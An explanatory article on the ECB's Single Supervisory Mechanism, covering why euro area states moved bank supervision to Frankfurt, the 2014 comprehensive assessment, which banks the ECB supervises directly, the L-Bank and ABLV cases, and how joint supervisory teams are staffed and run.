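# Direct supervision of euro area banks by the European Central Bank: the Single Supervisory Mechanism

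## Why euro area states moved bank supervision to the ECB

Under the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities jointly supervise euro area banks. Before the SSM began work on 4 November 2014, each state supervised its own banks, and the ECB was chiefly responsible for monetary policy. The ECB now directly supervises more than 100 banks, which hold around 85% of banking assets in the participating countries, according to the ECB's *Frequently asked questions*. The SSM is part of the banking union, the shared EU arrangements for supervising banks and handling their failure.

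The ECB's highest decision-making body is the Governing Council, which also sets interest rates. Its members are the governors of the euro area's national central banks and the ECB's executives. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, questions the ECB about its supervision. National supervisors, such as BaFin in Germany, provide some of the staff who supervise the large banks and directly supervise about 2,000 smaller ones.

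### What a bank supervisor does

A bank lends money for years that its depositors may want back at any time. Few depositors can judge whether the loans are good, so a public supervisor does it for them. The supervisor licenses the bank and vets anyone who wants to buy a large stake in it. It checks that the bank can absorb losses and meet withdrawals, examines how managers run it, and intervenes when the bank's condition worsens. *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013*, the law that created the SSM, gives the ECB these tasks.

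Supervising banks is separate from writing the rules. EU legislators decide how much capital banks in general must hold, and the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, drafts the technical standards. The supervisor applies those rules to a particular bank and may demand more than the minimum. Much of this work requires judgement. For example, a rule can require a bank to set money aside for loans that will probably not be repaid, but someone has to read a borrower's file and decide whether that borrower is likely to repay. Nicolas Véron (2024), in *Europe's banking union at ten*, argues that strict supervision can partly make up for weak rules, but not the other way round.

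Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to repay, mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Losses reduce capital first. Because some assets are riskier than others, the rules multiply each by a risk weight before comparing the total with capital. Here is an invented bank with simplified weights:

| Assets | Amount (€ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount (€ million) |
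|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 24 | 0% | 0 |
| Home loans | 40 | 35% | 14 |
| Company loans | 36 | 100% | 36 |
| Total | 100 | | 50 |

Suppose deposits and other debt fund €95 million of these assets and shareholders fund the remaining €5 million. The shareholders' money counts as Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), the most loss-absorbing kind of capital. The CET1 ratio is CET1 capital divided by risk-weighted assets, here €5 million divided by €50 million, or 10%.

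Suppose an inspector then concludes that €2 million of the company loans are worthless. Capital falls to €3 million, risk-weighted assets fall to €48 million, and the ratio drops to 6.25%. If the supervisor requires 8%, the bank needs another €0.84 million of capital. A more lenient inspector would have left the loans at face value, and the ratio would have stayed at 10%.

### The loop between banks and governments

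When the financial crisis began in 2007, European governments assumed that each would rescue its own failing banks. This tied each state's credit to the health of its banks. If investors expect large bank losses, they also expect the government to borrow heavily to cover them, so they demand higher interest and its existing bonds lose value. Domestic banks usually own many of those bonds, so the fall weakens them further and makes the state's promise to rescue them less credible. For example, if a bank with €5 million of capital held €24 million of government bonds and they lost a tenth of their value, it would lose €2.4 million, almost half its capital, on assets the rules treated as risk-free.

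In Ireland, the trouble began with the banks. In late September 2008 the government, wrongly believing that the country's banks were solvent, guaranteed all their deposits and nearly all their other borrowing. As Véron recounts, the cost of rescuing the banks forced the state into an international assistance programme in autumn 2010.

In Spain the trouble centred on the savings banks, or *cajas*, which had lent heavily against property. In May 2012 the state partly nationalised Bankia, the country's fourth-largest bank, which held some 10% of Spanish deposits. Later that month Bankia asked for €19 billion, the largest bank rescue in Spanish history (The Express Tribune, *Requesting Rescue*, 2012). A Spanish economic journalist told Euronews (2012) that a €23 billion injection could add two percentage points to the public deficit. On one Thursday in May, Bankia's shares plunged on reports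 of deposit withdrawals, and the Treasury had to pay around 5% on three- and four-year bonds, according to EITB's *Spain beset by bank crisis, recession, bond pressure*. The banks were only part of the reason for the market pressure, since new figures had also confirmed a recession that day.

By June 2012, Spanish and Italian borrowing costs had reached 6 to 7%, a level the European Policy Centre (2012) called unsustainable. Spain requested help on 25 June, and the other euro area states agreed to lend it up to €100 billion. According to the European Commission's *Financial assistance to Spain*, Spain eventually used about €38.9 billion to recapitalise banks and €2.5 billion for a company that took over bad assets. Bankia needed almost half the total.

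The loop between banks and governments does not explain the whole euro crisis. In Greece, Véron notes, the government's own finances were clearly the main problem, and in Italy high public debt came before the banks' funding difficulties. A new supervisor also could not break the loop alone. Better supervision makes costly bank failures rarer, but the government still has to pay when one occurs, and banks still hold the government's bonds.

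### Leniency at home

Before the crisis, national supervisors had judged that every European bank met its capital requirements. Véron counts Finland as the only one of the 13 states then in the euro area without a conspicuous supervisory lapse that ended in a taxpayer-funded rescue. He attributes these lapses to "banking nationalism", in which governments wanted large domestic banks that would buy their bonds and lend to favoured companies, and supervisors who answered to the same governments were slow to intervene.

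Véron's main example is the 2007 takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The buyers included Royal Bank of Scotland and the Belgian-Dutch group Fortis, and Monte dei Paschi di Siena soon bought one of the Italian businesses. He argues that authorities in Britain, Belgium and Italy barely scrutinised the deals, partly because they liked to see a national champion grow. Royal Bank of Scotland and Fortis collapsed in 2008, and Monte dei Paschi declined more slowly. In other countries, supervisors used their power to vet new owners to keep foreign buyers out.

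Véron campaigned for a banking union and popularised the term, so he is not a neutral witness, but other accounts of Spain support part of his argument. Santos (2017) writes in *El Diluvio* that the solvency problems were concentrated in the *cajas*, which were so poorly governed that regional political elites could capture them. The Bank of Spain's inspectors set out their grievances about the period in an internal report that leaked in January 2013. The Bank rejected the allegations, according to the title of a European Sources Online record, *Bank of Spain rejects audit allegations* (2013).

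Supervisors may have made honest mistakes rather than shown favouritism. The Elcano Royal Institute (2021) lists misdiagnosis by the political authorities, slow reactions, dependence on market funding and bad luck among the causes of the Spanish crisis. Moving decisions to Frankfurt helps against favouritism by putting distance between a supervisor and national politicians, but it does not by itself make anyone better at spotting a property bubble. Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, made an argument in her 2024 speech *Financial integration in Europe* that also applies to honest mistakes, which is that a supervisor responsible for banks in many countries can compare them more easily and identify outliers.

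States had already tried cooperating without transferring power. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors met from 2004, but it could not force its members to apply common standards. It coordinated an EU-wide stress test in 2010, and its successor, the European Banking Authority, coordinated another in 2011. These tests missed problems at banks that failed soon afterwards. The Council of the European Union concluded in the preamble to the 2013 regulation that "mere coordination is not enough".

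### From the June 2012 summit to the handover

The legal basis for the move dates from 1991, when governments were negotiating the Maastricht Treaty, which created the euro. The French, German and British governments resisted any supervisory role for the future central bank, but Dutch negotiators salvaged a clause that allowed one later. That clause is now Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It allows the Council, where the governments meet, to vote unanimously to give the ECB "specific tasks" in the prudential supervision of banks (supervision of their soundness), but not of insurers.

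Governments did not use the clause for this purpose until Spain's banks needed capital. On 26 June 2012 the finance ministers of Germany, France, Italy and Spain met secretly in a hotel at Charles de Gaulle airport. Wolfgang Schäuble, the German minister, said he could accept the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a joint rescue fund then in preparation, putting capital directly into Spanish banks, which would have spared the Spanish state from borrowing the money. His condition was a genuine European supervisor. According to Véron, he had good reason to expect France to refuse. Emmanuel Macron, then an adviser to President François Hollande, accepted immediately.

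Euro area leaders put the bargain in writing three days later. The Council of the European Union's *Euro Area Summit Statement* (2012) called it "imperative to break the vicious circle between banks and sovereigns". The leaders asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for a proposal based on Article 127(6), and said that the ESM could recapitalise banks directly once an effective supervisor existed. Setting up the supervisor first suited the likely creditors, who were reluctant to pay for losses that another country's supervisor had allowed to build up.

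The plan for a supervisor went ahead, but within weeks German officials backed away from the other half of the bargain, direct recapitalisation of Spanish banks. Véron still credits the summit with helping to end the acute crisis, because the leaders' show of trust gave ECB President Mario Draghi room to promise, on 26 July, to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Herman Van Rompuy, who chaired the summit, later recalled Draghi calling the leaders' decision a game-changer. Other participants deny the connection, and Véron concedes that nobody can know what the ECB would have done otherwise.

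Using Article 127(6) let governments avoid a treaty change, which they thought too slow and risky, but it limited their options. The ECB could take on only prudential supervision, so consumer protection and the policing of money laundering stayed with national authorities. The Governing Council had to keep the formal final say, as the treaty requires. The article also required a unanimous vote, so Britain, which was outside the euro, could ask for new voting rules at the European Banking Authority (EBA) in return for its support. Those rules needed the European Parliament's approval, which gave Parliament an effective veto over the whole package, even though Article 127(6) entitles it only to be heard. Parliament used this veto to obtain better access to information.

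The Commission proposed on 12 September 2012 that the ECB supervise every euro area bank. In December the governments narrowed direct supervision to "significant" banks, mostly the large ones, which mattered greatly to Germany because it has many local savings and cooperative banks. The Council adopted the regulation on 15 October 2013. The planners had also envisaged common deposit insurance, which is still missing, as a contributor to Eurofi's *Breaking the banking union deadlock* (2026) regrets.

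### The examination before the handover

The regulation required the ECB to examine the banks before it began supervising them. This "comprehensive assessment" covered 130 banks with €22.0 trillion in assets, 81.6% of the total in the participating countries, according to the ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014).

The ECB's comprehensive assessment began with an asset quality review, which checked whether the banks' assets were worth what their books showed at the end of 2013. National supervisors organised the review using a common ECB method and brought in outside auditors and property appraisers. They kept each bank's usual auditor and day-to-day supervisor off its review. The review covered more than 119,000 borrowers and reassessed about 170,000 items of collateral. A stress test then projected each bank's capital to the end of 2016 under an official economic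 forecast and under a severe downturn. The banks ran the projections themselves, and national supervisors and the ECB challenged the results. To pass, a bank needed a CET1 ratio of at least 8% after the asset review and under the forecast, and at least 5.5% in the downturn.

The reviewers cut the value of the banks' assets by €47.5 billion, including €12.0 billion at Italian banks and €7.6 billion at Greek ones. Non-performing exposures, roughly loans that are in serious arrears or unlikely to be repaid in full, rose by €135.9 billion once the reviewers applied a single definition. Twenty-five banks fell short of the capital thresholds by a total of €24.6 billion. After counting capital raised during 2014, the ECB put the remaining shortfall at €9.5 billion across 13 banks. Monte dei Paschi had reported a CET1 ratio of 10.2%. The asset review lowered it to 7.0%, and in the simulated downturn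 it fell to −0.1%.

With the banks' own asset values, the stress test would have produced a shortfall of €11.2 billion; the corrections from the asset review more than doubled it. Reported capital ratios had therefore not been comparable across countries. The corrections do not prove that banks had cheated or that lenient supervisors had covered for them. The ECB pointed out that it had often adjusted values where a bank had broken no accounting rule, because the rules allowed several approaches and the ECB had chosen a stricter or more uniform one.

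Several critics thought the examination was too lenient. Morris Goldstein, a specialist in bank capital whom Véron quotes, did not find its main conclusions credible. Among other things, the ECB had tested capital only against risk-weighted assets, which banks can understate by choosing favourable weights, and had left out a scenario of falling prices, although deflation then looked likely. Later events gave the critics some support. The ECB's table showed that Veneto Banca, an Italian regional lender, had already covered its €0.71 billion shortfall by raising €0.74 billion, but in 2017 the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail.

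Véron describes the 2014 exercise as selective forbearance, rigorous on the whole but with exceptions. He attributes the exceptions to the ECB's dependence on national supervisors, who did most of the examination while the ECB was still hiring its supervisory staff. The ECB also needed their goodwill to build the new system, which gave it a reason not to expose too much of what they had missed.

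## Which banks and which powers moved to the ECB

The 2013 regulation sets five tests for whether a bank is "significant", and a bank that meets any one of them normally comes under the ECB's direct supervision. The tests apply to a banking group as a whole. In its annual report, the ECB (2026) counts 112 significant groups, which together contain 820 supervised entities.

### The five tests

The tests below come from the Council of the European Union's regulation, and the figures for cross-border business come from the Croatian National Bank's *What makes a bank a significant institution?* (2020).

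| Test | When a bank counts as significant |
|---|---|
| Size | Its assets exceed €30 billion. |
| National importance | Its assets exceed 20% of its home state's GDP and are at least €5 billion. The ECB may also confirm a national supervisor's view that a bank matters to the domestic economy, after examining its balance sheet. |
| Cross-border business | It has subsidiary banks in more than one participating state, its assets exceed €5 billion, more than 20% of its assets or liabilities are cross-border, and the ECB decides to treat it as significant. |
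| Public rescue money | It has requested or received aid directly from the ESM, the joint rescue fund, or its predecessor. |
| Rank | It is one of the three most significant banks in its state. |

A bank with €12 billion of assets in a state with a GDP of €50 billion is significant because its assets equal 24% of GDP, above the 20% threshold, even though they are far below €30 billion. In a state with a GDP of €400 billion, the same bank's assets would equal only 3% of GDP, and it would stay with the national supervisor unless it met another test. The €5 billion floor excludes very small banks in very small economies from the GDP test. A bank with €4 billion of assets in a state with a GDP of €15 billion has assets above 20% of GDP but below the floor, although it could still qualify by rank.

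The rescue test covers only direct aid. The 2012 rescue of Spanish banks was indirect because the aid went through the state. A bank rescued that way does not automatically become significant, but the regulation lists indirect aid as a case in which the ECB may choose to supervise a bank directly.

Under the same thresholds, the share of banking that moved to ECB supervision differed widely between countries. The ECB's annual report counts 1,828 smaller banks, 77% of them in Germany and Austria. Smaller banks hold only 1.5% of banking assets in France, but more than a third in Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Malta. Supervision of almost all French banking therefore moved to the ECB, while BaFin and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, kept direct supervision of a large part of German banking.

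The ECB reviews the list every year. The list had 129 groups in 2015, with average assets of €169 billion, and the latest has 112, with average assets of €233 billion. Mergers account for part of the change. In 2025, for example, Monte dei Paschi took control of Mediobanca, another significant Italian bank. A bank that briefly shrinks below a threshold stays under ECB supervision, because the regulation allows a change of status only after a substantial and lasting change in circumstances.

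### Smaller banks and the L-Bank case

National supervisors make most decisions about smaller banks, but they follow the ECB's guidelines and general instructions and send it their most important draft decisions for comment. The ECB can take over direct supervision of a smaller bank at any time if this is necessary "to ensure consistent application of high supervisory standards". It must consult the national supervisor first but does not need its consent.

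The ECB has used its takeover power on growing banks and on banks that no longer met a test for direct supervision. It supervised the European holding company of Revolut, an app-based bank, under this power until the company's assets passed €5 billion and 20% of GDP. The ECB had supervised Artea as one of the three most significant banks in Lithuania. In 2025 it changed the legal ground to the takeover power, which kept Artea under direct supervision.

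In September 2014, the ECB classified Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg (L-Bank), a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg with assets of more than €30 billion, as significant. L-Bank contested this because it wanted to stay under German supervision. It argued that it qualified for the regulation's exception for "particular circumstances" because it carried little risk and could hardly become insolvent, so German supervision was sufficient.

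The General Court of the European Union ruled against L-Bank (*The General Court dismisses the action brought by the Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg*, 2017), and the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected its appeal (*Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg*, 2019). The judges held that a bank above the threshold qualifies for the exception only if it shows that national supervisors would achieve the regulation's aims better than the ECB would. L-Bank had argued mainly that national supervisors would do well enough. It also objected that the judges' test was impossible to meet, but the Court of Justice saw nothing that prevented a bank from presenting such evidence.

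The larger dispute was over who holds the power to supervise smaller banks. L-Bank argued that the regulation had transferred power over significant banks only, and that national authorities had kept their own power over the rest. The Court of Justice rejected this because Article 4 makes the ECB "exclusively competent" for the listed tasks, covering "all" banks in the participating states. National supervisors who oversee a small savings bank are therefore assisting the ECB, carrying out part of the ECB's task under its control.

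Cuomo (2022), in *Unus Pro Omnibus, Omnes Pro Uno*, accepts this reading and describes the ECB and the national supervisors as a single administration with the ECB at its core. Anzini (2019), in *What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism?*, finds the judgment unconvincing because banking supervision belongs to the EU's internal market policy, which the treaties generally treat as a power shared between the EU and its member states. The courts' reading is nevertheless the law, and it makes the takeover power easier to justify, because the ECB resumes a task that was already its own when it takes over supervision of a smaller bank.

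L-Bank lost its appeal in 2019 but still got what it wanted, because EU legislators had exempted German development banks from the main EU banking directive and the exemption took effect that year. BaFin explained that this removed L-Bank and two other large development banks, NRW.BANK and Landwirtschaftliche Rentenbank, from ECB supervision. The ECB can supervise only what EU law defines as a bank, and governments help to write that definition.

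### The tasks that moved

Article 4 lists what the ECB does. Its tasks are to:

- grant and withdraw banking licences;
- assess anyone who wants to buy or sell a large stake in a bank;
- act as home supervisor when a bank wants to open a branch or offer services in an EU state outside the system;
- enforce the rules on capital, liquidity, borrowing, large loans to single customers, securitisation (the repackaging of loans into tradable securities) and disclosure;
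- enforce the rules on how banks govern themselves, including the suitability of managers, risk controls, pay and the internal models that some banks use to calculate risk;
- review each bank, run stress tests, and demand extra capital or liquidity where the review finds a need;
- supervise banking groups as a whole, including their holding companies;
- take part in the extra supervision of groups that combine banking with insurance or other finance;
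- check banks' recovery plans and intervene early when a bank is about to breach its requirements.

The ECB decides on licences and the acquisition of large stakes for banks of all sizes. The founder of a new bank applies to the national supervisor, which assesses the application and drafts a decision, and the ECB makes the final decision. National supervisors carry out most other supervisory tasks for smaller banks. The powers that moved to the ECB do not include resolution, in which a public authority handles a failing bank outside ordinary insolvency.

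National authorities keep all supervisory tasks that the regulation does not assign to the ECB. They protect consumers, combat money laundering, oversee payment services and police banks' conduct in securities markets. They also supervise branches of banks from outside the EU, and lenders that count as banks only under national law.

People who deal with banks do not always know which powers the ECB has. Whistleblowers sent it 416 reports in 2025, but only 165 were about alleged breaches of the EU laws that its whistleblowing scheme covers. Most of the others concerned matters such as consumer protection.

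### Money laundering and the failure of ABLV

Preventing money laundering has caused the ECB more trouble than any other task left with national authorities, because a bank that launders money can collapse while its capital looks sound. The ECB became responsible for the soundness of ABLV, a Latvian bank with many foreign customers, because it was one of the three most significant banks in Latvia. The Latvian supervisor still checked ABLV's defences against money laundering.

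On 13 February 2018 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, named the Latvian bank ABLV an institution of "primary money laundering concern". It alleged that laundering was central to the bank's business, which ABLV denied, and proposed to bar US banks from holding accounts for it. Without such accounts, a bank can hardly make payments in dollars. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and within days the Latvian supervisor froze the bank's payments at the ECB's request. On 23 February the ECB determined that ABLV was failing or likely to fail because it was running out of cash, not because its loans had gone bad.

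When ABLV failed, Latvia lost one of its largest banks, and the ECB learned that its powers helped little in such a case. It could examine ABLV's capital, managers and internal controls, but it had no mandate to investigate whether particular customers were laundering money. An authority in Washington effectively decided when the bank would fail. The case shows that one supervisor cannot reliably judge a bank's soundness if another holds the evidence about its customers. Even with wider powers, the ECB might not have acted sooner, because investigating laundering takes skills and police contacts that a supervisor of capital and liquidity may lack.

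The ECB now receives more evidence about money laundering. It attends, as an observer, 66 groups in which authorities share information about money laundering risks at significant banks. It considers those risks in its yearly reviews, in its inspections and when it assesses managers. If a national authority finds serious breaches of money laundering rules, the ECB can withdraw the bank's licence. Such breaches were among the grounds for one withdrawal that a national supervisor initiated in 2025. Other authorities still hold the power to investigate laundering itself, but the ECB has had a cooperation agreement with the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority since 2025.

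### An EU body that applies national law

EU banking law consists of regulations, which apply directly and in the same words in every member state, and directives, which set a result that each state passes its own law to achieve. EU institutions normally apply EU law and leave national law to national authorities, but Article 4(3) requires the ECB to also apply the national laws that carry out directives and the choices states have made where an EU regulation gave them options.

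Member states could therefore move supervision to the ECB without first rewriting their banking laws. The drawback is that the ECB supervises banks under many national versions of the same rules. Much of the law on bank governance comes from a directive, so the ECB may have to assess a director in Milan under different provisions from a director in Madrid.

A change in one country's law can affect the ECB's workload. Italy stopped requiring a fresh suitability assessment each time a bank reappointed a director, unless important new facts had emerged. Mainly for this reason, the number of assessments that significant banks submitted to the ECB fell from 2,573 in 2023 to 1,557 in 2024.

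EU law limits how far national law binds the ECB, because it prevails where the two conflict. The ECB can also order a national supervisor to use powers that exist only in national law. When a bank challenges the ECB's reading of an ambiguous national provision, for example in Italian or Spanish law, EU judges decide what the provision means. Legislators have removed some of the differences between national laws. For instance, EU provisions that apply from January 2026 make the ECB the sole authority for approving mergers that produce a significant bank, which national laws had treated in different ways.

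### States outside the euro

Every euro area state takes part in the SSM automatically. An EU state with its own currency can join through "close cooperation". It must promise that its supervisor will follow the ECB's guidelines and requests. It must also pass a law requiring its supervisor to adopt the measures the ECB asks for, and give the ECB the information it needs to examine the state's banks.

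The ECB cannot issue binding decisions directly to banks in a non-euro state that has joined through close cooperation, so it instructs the national supervisor, which issues the decision under its own law. The supervisor normally has at least 48 hours to comply. If the state stops honouring its commitments, the ECB can issue a warning and, after 15 days without a remedy, suspend or end the cooperation. The state may also ask to leave after three years, an option that euro area members do not have.

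Bulgaria entered close cooperation on 1 October 2020. Three of its significant banks belonged to Belgian, Greek and Italian groups that the ECB already supervised, so Bulgarian supervisors joined the existing teams for those groups. The ECB set up a new team for the fourth, DSK Bank, whose parent is Hungarian and therefore outside the system. Close cooperation gave the ECB most of the practical control, but only because Bulgaria had agreed in advance to do as it asked. The ECB still had to act through the national supervisor until Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026. It now sends its decisions directly to Bulgarian banks and can lead inspections there.

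### Who pays

Banks pay for ECB supervision through an annual fee, which depends on their importance and risk. The ECB spent €689.8 million on supervision in 2025. About half went on the direct supervision of significant banks, and most of the rest on specialist work that supports all the supervisory teams, such as policy and inspections. Significant banks pay 95.5% of the total, an average of about €5.9 million per group, compared with roughly €17,000 for each smaller bank.

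The fees equal 0.16% of the supervised banks' administrative expenses and depreciation. This understates the cost of supervision because it leaves out the national supervisors' own spending and what banks spend on preparing data and answering questions. The ECB's Governing Council adopts the budget, so supervisors do not depend on a yearly vote by any national parliament. They also do not gain financially from punishing banks. The ECB took in €28.5 million from penalties in 2025, and it does not use that income to reduce the fees.

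## How a joint supervisory team works

Each significant bank has a joint supervisory team that supervises it from day to day. The team is made up of staff from the ECB and national supervisors, and an ECB official, the coordinator, leads it. The ECB had too few staff to do the job alone. When it took over in November 2014, its two departments for significant banks employed the equivalent of 330 full-time staff for nearly 120 banking groups. National supervisors had far more people, who knew the banks and spoke their languages, but they worked for the authorities that had missed so many problems before the crisis. The joint team was a compromise in which national staff would still do most of the work, but under a leader from outside their own authority.

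### Who appoints, instructs and employs the staff

The ECB's *SSM Framework Regulation* (2014), which sets out how the ECB and national supervisors cooperate, covers joint supervisory teams in Articles 3 to 6. Article 3 requires one team for each significant bank or banking group. A group with subsidiaries in several participating states therefore has a single team, with members from each state's supervisor. If a group's head office is outside the system, each of its significant subsidiaries inside the system has its own team. The team carries out the yearly Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), which assesses the bank's risks and helps determine its extra capital requirement. It also helps plan the bank's supervision, including inspections.

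Article 4, *Establishment and composition of joint supervisory teams*, puts the ECB in charge of how a team is made up, but each national supervisor chooses which of its employees to send. The ECB can require a national supervisor to change an appointment. An employee may serve in several teams. The ECB and the national supervisors must agree on how to use national staff, but the regulation does not specify how many people each supervisor must supply. Where a state has two authorities with supervisory tasks, such as BaFin and the Bundesbank in Germany, they must coordinate their participation. Article 5 deals with staff from national central banks, and Article 6 with the coordinator and the sub-coordinators, who organise the work of the national members.

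National members report to the coordinator on their work in the team. National supervisors themselves should also follow the ECB's instructions when they help with its tasks, according to the preamble reproduced in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1*. But the national supervisor still employs the team's national members, appraises them, decides on their careers and can move them to other work. Most national supervisors also limit how much of their employees' time the teams may use. The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016), a report by the EU's external auditor, counted 14 authorities with a cap of 80%, while the others ranged from a 75% cap to no cap.

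A coordinator can ask a Spanish analyst to finish a review of property loans by Friday, but the analyst's manager in Madrid, who writes the analyst's appraisal, may want other work done by then. The European Court of Auditors described these as conflicting reporting lines and warned that national staff might put national work first. The ECB objected to the word "conflicting" and called the lines parallel. The two superiors' demands probably don't conflict on most days, since team work takes up most of these employees' time. When they do, the national manager has more influence because that manager decides on promotions.

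In November 2015 the ECB started a pilot in which coordinators gave formal feedback on sub-coordinators, but not on other national staff. National supervisors were free to ignore the feedback, and the law in some countries may have prevented them from using it. Of the national supervisors that answered the auditors' questionnaire, 80% had received ECB feedback on their staff, but only 33% took it into account in their own appraisals.

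Where a non-euro state has joined the Single Supervisory Mechanism through close cooperation, the ECB's rules add a step to the chain of command. The national sub-coordinator deals directly with the bank and follows the coordinator's instructions.

### A year in the life of one team

A hypothetical Dutch bank with subsidiaries in Belgium, Germany and Spain would have a team made up of ECB staff in Frankfurt and staff of the Dutch, Belgian, German and Spanish authorities, coordinated by a Finnish ECB official. In a team of this size, the coordinator and sub-coordinators form a "core" team that allocates tasks, according to the ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams*. Each sub-coordinator is responsible for a subject or a territory. The Belgian sub-coordinator might cover liquidity for the whole group, and the Spanish one everything at the Spanish subsidiary. Teams work in English and tend to set up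 fixed groups that regularly discuss particular risks, according to BaFin's *Joint Supervisory Teams* (2018).

In autumn the team draws up a supervisory examination programme, which lists the main tasks for the next 12 months with their aims and approximate dates. Until 2023 a team had to assess every risk every year. It now makes a core assessment each year and spreads the detailed reviews over several years, according to the ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025). Suppose the Dutch bank has lent heavily against offices. The team schedules a detailed review of property lending and leaves interest rate risk, which caused no concern last time, for a later year. It also asks for an inspection of the German subsidiary, but it may not get one because there have historically been too few inspectors to meet demand. The bank now receives the programme before the year begins,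 rather than during the first quarter as it used to.

Over the following months, national members study the subsidiaries they know best and question their managers. The Spanish members can explain how long a Spanish court takes to let a bank sell a repossessed building, which affects what the loan is worth. Specialists elsewhere in the ECB compare the bank with similar ones. In the early years, this division of labour did not always work well. An internal ECB review in 2015 found that in some teams the national members consulted specialists at home while the ECB members asked specialists in Frankfurt the same question, which duplicated work and delayed decisions. Some sub-coordinators complained that national members were told too little about why the coordinator wanted a piece of work and got no feedback after delivering it. In the largest teams, sub-coordinators handed out most of the tasks,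 and the coordinator sometimes knew little about how well this worked.

Suppose the Spanish members now argue that the Spanish subsidiary's property valuations are normal for the local market, and the Belgian members think they are too high. The coordinator, who heads the team, can ask for figures from comparable banks and steers what goes into the draft. No national member has a veto, but according to BaFin, the team has to consult every authority represented in it before it submits a proposal. Those authorities also have representatives on the Supervisory Board, the ECB body that prepares supervisory decisions, so the Spanish authority can raise the matter again there if it remains unconvinced. A coordinator who expects this has a good reason to settle the argument inside the team, perhaps with milder wording than the ECB members wanted.

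At the end of the review, the team combines its findings on the bank's business model, governance and risk management, capital and liquidity. If it concludes that the bank needs more capital or must correct a weakness, it prepares a draft decision. Under the ECB's *SSM Supervisory Manual* (2018), the draft goes to the Supervisory Board and then to the Governing Council, and is adopted unless the Governing Council objects. The team then checks that the bank complies with the decision and takes the result into account in the next programme.

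### Coordinators from another country

The coordinator generally does not come from the country where the bank has its head office. This keeps the coordinator at a distance from former colleagues who might prefer a lenient view. The ECB appoints coordinators for three to five years, and both coordinators and other team members rotate regularly. Rotation keeps supervisors from growing too close to a bank, and a newcomer may question what a predecessor had come to accept. However, knowledge is lost with each change, and a new coordinator can take a long time to understand a group with several subsidiaries and thousands of borrowers.

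Language also makes it harder to appoint coordinators from outside a bank's home country. A bank may choose the language in which it deals with the ECB, but the team works in English. Some banks told the European Court of Auditors that their team had asked for English versions of national-language documents even though some of its members came from the bank's own country. These banks wanted coordinators who could read their chosen language. The ECB can sometimes find such a coordinator from another country, for example an Austrian for a German bank, but few outsiders read Finnish or Greek.

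The rule is a general policy that the ECB does not regard as legally binding, and at first it made many exceptions. At the time of the 2016 audit, 18 of 123 coordinators came from the home country of the bank they supervised. These banks were Belgian, German, Spanish and Italian, and most were among the smaller significant banks. The ECB planned to reassign these coordinators in three stages by about June 2017. The whole Supervisory Board, where national supervisors hold most of the seats, had approved the first coordinators. Later the Board's chair alone approved most appointments, which reduced the national supervisors' influence over who leads the teams.

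The nationality policy applies only to the coordinator. In 2016, at least 70% of the members of most teams for the largest and most complex banks came from the bank's home country, and the share was even higher in many teams for smaller banks. A foreign coordinator with a largely domestic team depends on its members for much of what he or she knows about the bank. As a partial remedy, the law allows the ECB to require national supervisory teams to include staff from other participating states, and requires it to arrange exchanges of staff with and among the national supervisors.

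### Inspection teams

Day-to-day supervisors work mostly from a bank's reports and from talks with its managers. Inspectors go to the bank to check whether the reports are right, by reading loan files, testing controls and tracing figures back to their origin. They form a separate team so that their checks are independent of the joint team's earlier judgements. A joint team that has accepted a bank's account of its loans for two years may find it awkward to discover that the account was wrong.

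The ECB sets up the inspection teams and chooses the head of each from its own staff or that of a national supervisor. As with the joint teams, it must consult the national supervisors and agree with them on the use of their staff. Outside experts, such as employees of audit firms, can join an inspection team but cannot lead it.

An inspection starts with a note in which the joint team's coordinator and the head of the inspection define what the inspectors will examine. The head then leads the investigation, drafts a report and hears the bank's comments. The ECB's inspection division and the head's own authority check the draft for consistency. They can ask for changes of substance, but the head can refuse, in which case the bank receives the head's version. The coordinator takes over again for the closing meeting and writes the recommendations, but cannot change the inspectors' findings.

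Despite this separation, an inspection may still be lenient towards a domestic bank, because its head may come from the bank's home supervisor. The ECB uses two arrangements to reduce the home supervisor's influence. In a cross-border inspection, the head comes from the ECB or from a supervisor in another country. In a mixed-team inspection, the head comes from the home supervisor, but some of the members come from the ECB or other countries' supervisors. A cross-border inspection protects better against leniency, because the head alone is responsible for the report.

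The ECB now wants joint teams to take a greater part in inspections so that they can follow up the findings more easily. It also plans more short inspections with small teams and a narrow scope. Closer contact between joint teams and inspectors should reduce duplicate requests to banks, but it could weaken the inspectors' independence if team members help to judge matters they have already judged.

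### What the 2016 audit found

The European Court of Auditors began its audit in June 2015, seven months after the system started, and adopted its report in October 2016. The auditors assessed the arrangements against EU law, international standards for bank supervision and the European Banking Authority's guidelines. They studied planning documents and staff files, interviewed ECB staff, and sent questionnaires to national supervisors and to banks, 69 of which replied. They did not see files on individual banks, owing to a dispute over their mandate, so their evidence is much stronger on how the ECB staffed the teams than on how well the teams supervised.

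The founders had aimed for roughly three national members for every ECB member. With 403 ECB posts budgeted for the teams, this implied 1,209 full-time national staff. In an ECB survey in October 2013, national supervisors put their contribution at 1,005, but by September 2014 the figure had fallen to 803.5. The ECB explained that the first count had wrongly included inspectors and other specialists, and later said the ratio was a shared benchmark and had never been a formal target. By March 2016 the ECB had 455 staff in the teams, and national supervisors had promised 830.5 in May 2015. On those figures, national staff made up about 65% of the total.

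In September 2015 the chair of the Supervisory Board wrote to the 21 national authorities about staffing. The ECB was satisfied with nine of them and asked the other 12 for more people. Six promised everything it had asked for, five promised part, and one refused at first but later agreed to part. The chair wrote that, per bank, the system had only about 60% of the capacity that American supervisors devoted to ongoing supervision. Some Board members replied to such complaints that they had never committed to any number, and that the ECB had treated their answers to a survey about how many people they had as promises.

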